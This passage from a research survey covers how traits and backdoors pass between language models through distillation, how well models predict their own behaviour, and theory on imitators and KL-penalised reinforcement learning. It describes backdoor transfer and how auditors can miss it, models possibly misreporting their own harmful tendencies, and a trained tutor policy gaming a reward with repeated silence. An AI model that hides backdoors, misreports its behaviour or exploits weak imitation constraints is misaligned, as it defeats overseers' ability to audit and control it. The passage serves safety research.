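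A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose teacher and imitator start with the same weights, and that training the teacher to have the trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the imitator's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small gradient step to reduce the squared difference changes the imitator's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of this change that lies in the teacher's direction is proportional to

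Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

This quantity can't be negative, so the step never moves the imitator away from the teacher along Δ, even if the input is a list of numbers. The guarantee no longer holds if the imitator starts from other weights, because its J is then different. Even with shared weights, the trait may not appear, because the step also changes the weights in other directions.

#### Rare tokens and number frequencies

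Most tokens in a teacher's text contain little information about its trait. Amjith and colleagues describe work by Schrodi and colleagues on divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. After the same list of numbers, for example, a cat-loving teacher might continue with 412 and an owl-loving one with 087. When researchers left these positions out of the training loss, most of the trait's transfer to the student disappeared. One proposed explanation for how numbers can transmit a preference is that the model's internal links between tokens overlap, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely.

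In some models, number frequencies alone can produce much of the transfer. Tang and colleagues counted how often a teacher began its answer with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the teacher's real lists in small Pythia models, and 5% to 36% as much in OLMo models. In earlier experiments with larger, instruction-trained models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so how the signal is stored seems to vary between models.

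The trait is therefore in the data, even though a reader can't see it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for a written instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the teacher's numbers. In 18 of 20 searches, the instruction they found named the right animal.

The method also worked on data from Llama models, whose imitators barely changed under the usual training. Hu and colleagues suspected that these imitators had failed to use information available to them. When the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the imitators' instructions, or trained only the part of the network that converts tokens into vectors, the Llama imitators picked up the preference too.

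#### Whether the effect depends on the fine-tuning method

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank controls the size of the addition. Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared, and they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA.

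Two other studies contradict that conclusion by showing transfer without LoRA. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, reports transfer at every LoRA rank and when training all the weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. Nief and colleagues may have missed the effect because they used an unsuitable learning rate or too little data.

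Their evidence that the effect is fragile still holds. They used Qwen's standard opening instruction when training imitators of a teacher that favoured wolves. When they tested the imitators with the same instruction, up to 50.4% of answers named a wolf. Without it, at most 13.1% did, close to the original model's 8.9%.

#### Whether teacher and imitator must share weights

Tang and colleagues also tested the role of shared weights, using families of models that differed in their random initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each imitator with control imitators whose teacher had no trait. The table shows how often an imitator's preference was stronger than that of every control, and how much the preferred animal's probability typically rose in those cases.

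| Teacher and imitator | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are far above chance, so transfer does not require shared weights. But shared weights make transfer through numbers much stronger, at least in Pythia. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the imitators became worse at modelling language, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

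When the imitators wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's full probabilities, sharing weights with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The text contained no bears, but the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear" at every position, so the data were more closely related to the preference than they seem. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer, and almost none remained between two Pythia models of different sizes.

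A trait can also pass between models in more ways through ordinary prose than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that, under certain conditions, normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about subjects such as New York City and Ronald Reagan to models from other families.

#### Imitators that inherit a different trait

Even when a trait transfers, the imitator's version may differ from the teacher's. Amjith and colleagues also trained imitators of teachers instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these imitators named a cat in 39% of their answers, nearly as often as imitators of cat-loving teachers. They had mostly picked up the teachers' focus on cats but not their hatred of them. The result varies by trait. Imitators of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely called it their favourite.

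In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) looked at sets of 30 related traits, such as colours or cities. In 75.3% of their tests, another trait gained more probability than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise an imitator's preference for green more than for emerald.

### Attitudes to harm in science answers

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (October 2026) reported a similar effect for a more serious trait than a favourite animal. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on the same 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people to achieve its task, and the other learned to avoid that risk.

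The researchers measured the difference with ManagerBench, a test in which a model must choose between an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 25% of the scenarios, the original model in 51%, and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56%. The two teachers did not differ significantly from the original model on knowledge tests or harmful requests.

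Both teachers then answered science and mathematics questions, giving their reasoning step by step. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The imitators were three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of which shared a base model with the teachers.

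For all three, imitators of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm less often than imitators of the harm-avoiding one. The table shows the two largest gaps and how they changed when the researchers excluded some tokens from the training loss. They excluded either the divergence tokens, about 2% of the text, or the same number of other tokens chosen at random.

| Imitator | Tokens left out | Harm avoided, harm-avoiding teacher | Harm avoided, harm-accepting teacher | Gap |
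|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 58.1% | 31.0% | 27.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Random | 53.6% | 27.5% | 26.1 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 points |

The teachers were 31 points apart, so these imitators reproduced most of the difference. Leaving out the divergence tokens narrowed the gap without significantly reducing accuracy on new science questions. Many of these tokens were ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the other. These words were divergence tokens in only some of the places where they occurred.

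Tang and Yen tried two other ways to remove the trait. When they had a third model paraphrase all the answers, the gap changed in size but remained. Further training on examples of safer and less safe answers made all the imitators avoid harm more often, but the Qwen imitator of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm 39% of the time, compared with 52% for an imitator of the original model after the same training.

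The effect varied between models. It was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite imitators of the two teachers hardly differed. The choice of teacher also had no consistent effect on whether imitators agreed to harmful requests. The imitators had picked up a tendency in one kind of decision without becoming more or less safe in general.

### Why broad traits pass on more easily

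Mansurov and colleagues compared a broad change with a narrow one. Besides the backdoored teachers, they trained teachers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and distilled them in the same way. The smallest Qwen model answered 50.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 56.3% after training only on number sequences from a teacher trained on ARC-Challenge, and 47.4% after training on number sequences from an ordinary teacher. The Gemma models, which already scored much higher, showed no such benefit.

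The gains on GPQA, a harder science test, were similar but less convincing. The same Qwen model scored 29.8% after training on numbers from the specially trained teacher and 28.3% after training on numbers from the ordinary one, a difference of three correct answers out of 198 questions.

The proposed explanation for the contrast is that some properties change the teacher's ordinary output more than others. Broad training shifts the teacher's probabilities at many positions in any text. Developers of a backdoor train the teacher to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so its probabilities barely change on ordinary inputs. In the calculation for shared weights, JΔ is therefore close to zero on those inputs, and learning from them barely moves the imitator towards the backdoor. Full probabilities help because they reveal shifts too small to affect a few thousand sampled answers.

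This account also applies to abilities that unlearning has suppressed. Unlearning removes most signs of such an ability from the model's output, so an imitator trained on that output from random starting weights has little to learn the ability from. An imitator that starts from the suppressed model's weights already has the ability.

A trait can pass from teacher to student even if it is rare or conditional. A teacher's attitude to harm affects its decisions only in certain dilemmas, and the science questions contained none. But the training that changed this attitude also changed about 2% of the teacher's word choices in unrelated answers. If those changes explain how the trait passes on, researchers could predict whether a backdoor will pass on by counting how often the teacher's predictions on ordinary text differ from those of the same model without the backdoor.

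The way researchers measure inheritance may exaggerate the contrast. A preference for cats can grow gradually, and a survey of many answers will detect a small increase. Mansurov and colleagues tested for the backdoor by having each imitator always write its most probable token, so an imitator whose chance of refusing had risen from zero to 30% could have shown no sign of the backdoor.

### What a clean imitator shows about its teacher

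An auditor who can't examine a teacher directly might test an imitator instead. If the imitator learned from ordinary text, a clean result is almost no evidence about whether the teacher has a backdoor, even if the auditor tested the right trigger. Mansurov and colleagues' text-trained imitators refused 1.7% of triggered requests, although their teachers refused nearly all of them. Models that had never had a backdoored teacher refused 2.2%.

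A clean result is only slightly stronger evidence if the imitator learned from full probabilities. Some of those imitators refused only 6.5% of triggered requests, so a small test could easily miss the difference.

A backdoor in the imitator doesn't prove that the teacher has one. Sumit and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma models learned a backdoor from 150 examples without any teacher. They recommend that auditors test the teacher and imitator on the same inputs, try the trigger in several positions, and train a control imitator on the same prompts with no teacher.

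Training data may be unsafe for other models even when one imitator shows no sign of the teacher's preference. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's preference from data that had no visible effect on Llama imitators, and changing the training was enough to bring it out. Tang and colleagues found that an imitator sometimes picked up more of a preference from a teacher built on a different base model than from one built on its own. This happened in 13 of their 30 pairs when the imitators learned from full probabilities.

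A missing backdoor is an improvement for a developer who plans to use the imitator in place of the teacher. It is a serious error if the developer uses the imitator to forecast what the teacher will do, because the imitator will predict an ordinary answer to a prompt that contains the trigger, but the teacher will refuse.

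## Models trained to predict another model's answers

A model trained to predict another model's answers may only have to predict one property of each answer, such as whether a number will be even. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict such properties of their own answers. They also trained other models to predict the same properties of those answers, and these models were less accurate.

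### Predicting a property of an answer

Suppose a model continues the sequence "1, 4, 6" with 2. In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the same prompt and ask whether the model's answer would be odd or even. The correct reply is "even". The researchers ask about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could simply respond to the quoted prompt. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

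Other questions were about the second letter of an answer, its first word, or whether the model would choose the option that made more money. Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries. The test asked about the same properties but used six other datasets, including stories and lists of animals. The baseline was always guessing the most common answer. If 80% of a model's numbers are even, always guessing "even" scores 80%, so only a higher score shows that the model can predict its answers to particular prompts.

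Before training, the models did about as well as the baseline. Training raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Meta's Llama 70B, and Llama on GPT-4o's behaviour.

| Model whose answers were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

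GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama 17 percentage points less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Llama also predicted GPT-4o less accurately than GPT-4o predicted itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

### Tests of other explanations

Training GPT-4o on more examples of the same kind would probably not have closed its accuracy gap with Llama. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples of Llama's behaviour from 1,000 to 30,000, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000. This is slightly higher than in the main comparison but still far below Llama's 48.5%. Richer examples might have closed the gap, since the examples used each gave one property of one answer, which is much less information than the full probabilities used in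 some kinds of distillation.

The researchers also compared how well the models predicted the probabilities of different answers. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training examples contained only the most probable answer, so they did not show these proportions. On lists of animals, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average error for the second letter from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. With cross-training, the error was still 21.3. Llama's advantage was less clear on ethical choices and multiple-choice questions.

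In another experiment, researchers taught GPT-4o to predict its own answers, then changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data included no questions about what GPT-4o would do, but the training changed some of its answers to prompts outside that data. On those prompts, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, so it wasn't just recalling facts about its earlier behaviour.

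*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a related effect in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Researchers trained it to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. It then became better at predicting those words, without any training on questions about itself. Training a model to give an answer can therefore be enough to change its predictions of what it will answer.

### The argument for privileged access

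*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the privileged access hypothesis. It holds that a suitably prompted or trained model can use internal information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. Applied to Llama and GPT-4o, Binder and colleagues' argument runs as follows:

1. Both models trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour.
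2. GPT-4o is at least as good as Llama at learning from examples.
3. If Llama's predictions depended only on what the examples show, GPT-4o should therefore predict Llama at least as well.
4. Llama predicts itself better.
5. Llama must therefore be using information about itself that the examples do not contain.

The conclusion is plausible, since Llama's weights determine its answers and contain far more information than 30,000 examples. It is harder to explain how Llama uses that information. Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation, in which a model internally works out its answer and then reports the requested property of that answer. For example, when asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and then reply "u".

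Self-simulation doesn't require a model to examine its own thinking. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation, which is processing about the model's own processing. It classes self-simulation as a form of privileged access because the simulated answer can't be recovered from the prompt alone.

### Similar models predict each other better

Self-simulation also suggests a simpler account of the advantage. A model could use its own likely answer to guess another model's, and this would work better the more alike they are. Suppose a model can predict a property of its own answer 90% of the time. A close relative gives the same answer on 95% of prompts, and an unrelated model on 50%. Ignoring wrong guesses that happen to match, the model would be right about itself 90% of the time, about its relative 86%, and about the unrelated model 45%. It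 would predict its own answers much better than an unrelated model could, but only because it is most similar to itself.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this account on 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured how much more probability each model assigned to one than the other. They also asked each model which sentence was better. If models have privileged access, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's probabilities.

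The correlation between one model's verbal answers and another's probabilities rose with the similarity of the two models, but it never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers had no extra advantage in matching its own probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

The models Song and colleagues tested had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found that models had little ability to predict themselves before such training. Song and colleagues also asked which sentence was better English, which is not a question about the model. They therefore did not refute the earlier result, but they identified a missing control. Binder and colleagues never tested whether a near-identical model trained on the same examples could predict Llama as well as Llama predicted itself.

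The changed-behaviour experiment does not provide this control, because the similarity account also predicts its result. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, but the new GPT-4o is also more similar to itself than to its earlier version.

### Models that explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, included close relatives in a different kind of test. They took patterns of internal activity from Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe the text that produces them, for example "city names". Both scores in the table are out of 100. The first is another language model's rating of how well each description matched a reference. The second measures how well the descriptions predicted where a pattern would appear, using a type of pattern absent from training.

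| Model writing the descriptions | Match with reference | Prediction on unfamiliar patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model described) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with aligned activity | 74.1 | 33.8 |

Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access, but Llama-3-8B did as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse until they trained a layer to translate the smaller model's activity into its format. Similarity between the models therefore explains much of the advantage. Li and colleagues acknowledge this by proposing that similar internal activity predicts success.

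In another test, the explainers needed only text. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, and explainers had to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's correctly 58.1% of the time. This comparison did not include a close relative of Qwen, so the large advantage could still come from similarity between the explainer and the model it explains.

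Other studies of how changes to a prompt affect a model's answers have mixed results. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) found that a stronger Qwen model could predict these effects in Llama better than Llama could, but that Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did have an advantage in predicting themselves. Binder and colleagues found no such advantage for Llama in predicting whether it would change its answer if a user said "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

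*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour more than another model's explanation of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other explanations all came from models in other families, so this result doesn't rule out similarity either.

### Agreement can hide self-knowledge

Comparing models can also miss privileged knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama would answer a question correctly. But different models often fail on the same questions, so a model may predict another's mistakes well just by recognising which questions are hard.

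*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own internal activity predicts the correctness of its answers better than another model's activity does. The study trained simple classifiers on both kinds of activity, using three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

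On the remaining factual questions, where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5%, but it gave none in mathematics. A plausible reason is that each model has memorised different facts, while any competent model can detect how hard a calculation is. The result shows that a model contains useful information, but not that it can use that information when asked about itself.

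In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey changed one model's internal state instead of comparing different models. He added activity associated with a concept, such as text in capitals, to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, it detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Similarity between models can't explain these successes, because the control was the same model without the injection. But reporting an injected concept is a different task from predicting an answer.

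*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could judge their own sampling temperature from a sentence they had written. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. The test is demanding because the sampler applies the temperature after the network has computed its probabilities.

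### Using one model to forecast another

Whichever explanation is right, a developer who wants to forecast a model should start with that model or a close relative, as Levy and colleagues did. A forecaster built from the model's own weights might also contain a backdoor that an imitator trained on ordinary text would not learn. Self-simulation could then reveal what the model does when the trigger is present, but Binder and colleagues did not test this.

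Even when predicting their own answers, models were wrong about half the time in the main experiment. They could not beat the baseline on properties of longer answers, such as whether a film review they wrote would be positive, what they would call a story's main character, or how long an answer would be. If models predict their answers by simulating themselves, that would explain the failure, because a network can't work out a whole story internally before it writes the first word of its reply. The researchers point out that for short answers, a developer can run the model instead of asking it for a prediction.

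The training also helped little on unfamiliar questions. On a test of models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, GPT-4o trained to predict itself scored 48%, and a control trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 49%. The one clear improvement was in predicting tokens, which closely resembles the training task.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found the same limit in newer models. Training on 30,000 examples raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting properties of single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but barely improved its predictions of its general tendencies, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure. In related experiments, training models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so a model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before the training.

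Without such training, a model's answers about itself predicted its tendencies poorly. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and measured behaviour across nine evaluations and up to 12 models.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
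| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models also predicted less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully determine whether the models didn't know how they would behave or deliberately misreported it. Either way, a model's assurance that it would not do something is weak evidence that it won't.

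Other models' behaviour is a better guide on average, but it can't show how one model differs from the rest. Its correlation with the target's behaviour was 0.89 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), but −0.09 for policy violations by agents, where models differed much more from one another.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools for reading a model's internal activity help a forecaster predict if editing a prompt will change the model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". None of the three tools tested improved the forecaster's predictions. They often picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused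 the other.

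## Theoretical arguments about imitators in unfamiliar situations

Real networks copy badly partly for practical reasons, such as too few layers or a training procedure that produces the wrong weights. Theorists set these reasons aside by studying an ideal imitator, which has unlimited computing power and learns everything it can from the record of its teacher's behaviour. Even this imitator can't predict with certainty what its teacher would do in a situation unlike any in the record.

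### The ideal Bayesian imitator

The ideal imitator keeps a list of candidate models of the teacher. Each candidate ν is a complete policy with a starting weight, and the weights add up to 1. Whenever the teacher acts, the imitator multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights. Its own policy is the weighted average of the candidates:

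ξ(a | h) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(a | h)

where h is the history so far and w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν.

Suppose the imitator learns a bank night guard's job from a record of thousands of nights, none with a power cut. Under candidate A, the guard never opens the vault. Candidate B matches A on every ordinary night, but has the guard open the vault half the time during a power cut. If A starts with 99% of the weight and B with 1%, the record leaves those weights unchanged, because A and B assign the same probability to what the guard did each night. In the first power cut, the imitator opens the vault with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

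A candidate that was wrong about ordinary nights would soon lose almost all its weight. If it gave each of the guard's actions 10% less probability than A did, 100 observations would multiply its weight relative to A's by 0.9¹⁰⁰, leaving about 0.003% of the original ratio. But observing more ordinary nights doesn't help to decide between A and B, however many there are.

This is compatible with the standard guarantee for Bayesian prediction. If the true policy has prior weight w, the expected KL divergence from teacher to imitator, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w). Here the limit is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.010 nats, and the power cut contributes about 0.005 nats. That contribution is small because the divergence averages over the teacher's actions, and the real guard never opens the vault. The divergence from imitator to teacher is infinite.

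In Solomonoff induction, the candidates are all the policies that a program can compute, and each extra bit in a program halves its starting weight. Turning A into B takes only a short extra instruction, so the candidates include a version of B for every new event and odd reaction that a program can describe. The simplest versions have the most starting weight.

### Acting only where the leading candidates agree

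The remedy that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose lets the imitator hand a decision back to the teacher. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps the leading ones. A candidate counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives.
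3. It acts with these probabilities. They add up to less than 1 if the candidates disagree, and with the remaining probability it asks the teacher to choose.
4. It updates the weights only on actions the teacher chose, so it never treats its own guesses as evidence about the teacher.

With α at 0.001, both A and B are leading candidates when the power fails. A gives probability 1 to keeping the vault shut and B gives 0.5, so the lower probability is 0.5. For opening the vault, the lower probability is zero. The imitator therefore keeps the vault shut half the time, asks the guard half the time, and never opens it on its own. Each time the guard is asked and keeps the vault shut, B's weight roughly halves. After the guard has done this four times, B is no longer a leading candidate, and the imitator stops asking.

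The guarantees require the teacher's true policy to be one of the candidates, with some starting weight w, and α to be smaller than w. Unlike earlier theory, they don't require the environment to restart after a mistake. They also don't require the teacher to behave the same way over time. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy remains a leading candidate forever. As long as it does, the imitator's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the teacher's, so it can't do anything the teacher would never do.

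If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, the theorem on questions is

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Since the sum is finite, the imitator asks questions less often over time, but it may never stop. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t would satisfy a limit of this kind and still ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

A further theorem covers whole sequences of events. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the teacher acting throughout, it remains unlikely with the imitator. This needs a separate proof because the imitator can either choose an action itself or ask the teacher to choose. When the teacher's choices are included, an action's total probability can reach 1 + θₜ times its probability under the teacher alone, and the excess can build up over many steps. The resulting limit is very loose. With two actions,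 w = 0.01, α = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives no information about an event unless its probability under the teacher is below about e to the power of minus 17 million.

The method did much better in a simulated example than the theorems guarantee. An imitator with about half a million candidate policies learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. It made about 12,000 recommendations per run and asked the human agent for an average of 487 of them. No client quit in 20 runs. The theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubed probabilities for this example is above 10⁴⁴. But the candidates included the true policy and were simple enough for a computer to compare them all.

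In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced this work, alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which the imitator really does have to ask many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates with equal weight and only one is right. On almost every decision, a single wrong candidate disagrees with all the others. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the right candidate is the one that disagrees, and following the majority would be catastrophic. The imitator therefore has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and an accurate program for a person's behaviour would be so long that its starting weight would be minuscule.

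Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, accepted the example but thought it unrealistic because real observations usually contradict a large share of the wrong candidates at once. The number of questions then grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. Training the imitator on a long record before it acts would also raise the weight of the true policy. Neither of them had measurements from a realistic set of candidates. Another weakness is the assumption that the true policy is among the candidates, since Cohen, Hutter and Nanda expect any computer model of a real person to be somewhat wrong.

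### Penalties for departing from an imitator

An imitator that opens the vault in one power cut out of 200 is a small risk. The risk grows when developers use the imitator to restrain a second policy that seeks reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the standard objective for reinforcement learning on language models:

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training algorithms only approximate this objective. For a language model, π₀ is usually an imitator of human writers. The penalty is supposed to stop π from earning reward in ways those writers would never use.

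*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy under this objective multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by e^(r/β), then rescales them to sum to 1. In the bank example, the imitator opens the vault with probability 0.005. If opening it earns a reward 10β higher than keeping it shut, the odds of opening it rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best policy opens the vault 99% of the time. If π₀ were the real guard's policy, the probability of opening the vault would be zero, and no reward could raise it.

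A policy that always opens the vault has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.005), or about 5.3 nats, from the imitator, and an infinite divergence from the guard. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the imitator can be close to the teacher, and the new policy close to the imitator, while the new policy does things the teacher never would.

The new policy may also incur a penalty only once. A gave no probability to the action that opened the vault, so after that action B is the only candidate left. An imitator that updates on the whole history then puts all its weight on B, so the policy incurs little or no further penalty for doing whatever B would do next.

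Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for Solomonoff induction. For every candidate, the list also contains a copy that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. The copy's program is longer by about the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the target level of reward. If the extra length is 20 bits, the copy has about a millionth of the original's weight, however long the record is, and switching to its policy adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator. A reward-seeking policy can therefore wait for a simple new event and then do almost anything.

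More training data hardly helps, because it makes the simplest event yet to occur only slightly more complex. The researchers prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Measuring distance differently would not solve the problem. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under π₀. A limit on total variation distance would be worse, because moving 1% of the probability to an action adds the same distance whether the teacher sometimes takes that action or never does. Even if π₀ were a perfect copy of the teacher, only the actions that maximise the reward would become more likely.

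#### An experiment with a language model

To test whether a real imitator has this weakness, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model whose developers had trained it only to predict text. Mixtral wrote a pupil's lines in a conversation, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the tutor's. For each of the pupil's replies, the tutor received a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the tutor's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation was capped at 10 or 20 nats.

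With 20 nats, the tutor learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Silent turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The tutor used most of its nats in the first few turns, because once the transcript consisted of silent turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the tutor was silent less consistently.

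Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget left silent turns about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original Mixtral's over the 20-nat tutor's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat tutor's 85% of the time.

A policy within 10 nats of the human writers would have to resemble something they do in about one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tutors answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. They conclude that the trained policy was further from the human writers than from Mixtral, but this is a judgement because nobody can calculate the human writers' probabilities.

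The experiment supports the theory's claims that an imitator gives simple behaviour too much probability and that reinforcement learning finds and exploits this. It didn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward tend to be simple, and no unprecedented event set off the change. The evidence comes from only six runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh in which the tutor had learned to earn much less reward.

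In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the cautious imitator, which asks for help when candidate policies disagree. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the true policy is a leading candidate, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is at least as close to the teacher. In the bank example, the cautious imitator gives zero probability to opening the vault, so any policy that might open it would have infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

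The researchers could not test the cautious imitator, because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the leading candidates, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic. A policy under this constraint would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. It would also lose some of the advantages of superhuman intelligence, because people might never do what the best plan requires.

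### Whether an imitator could have aims of its own

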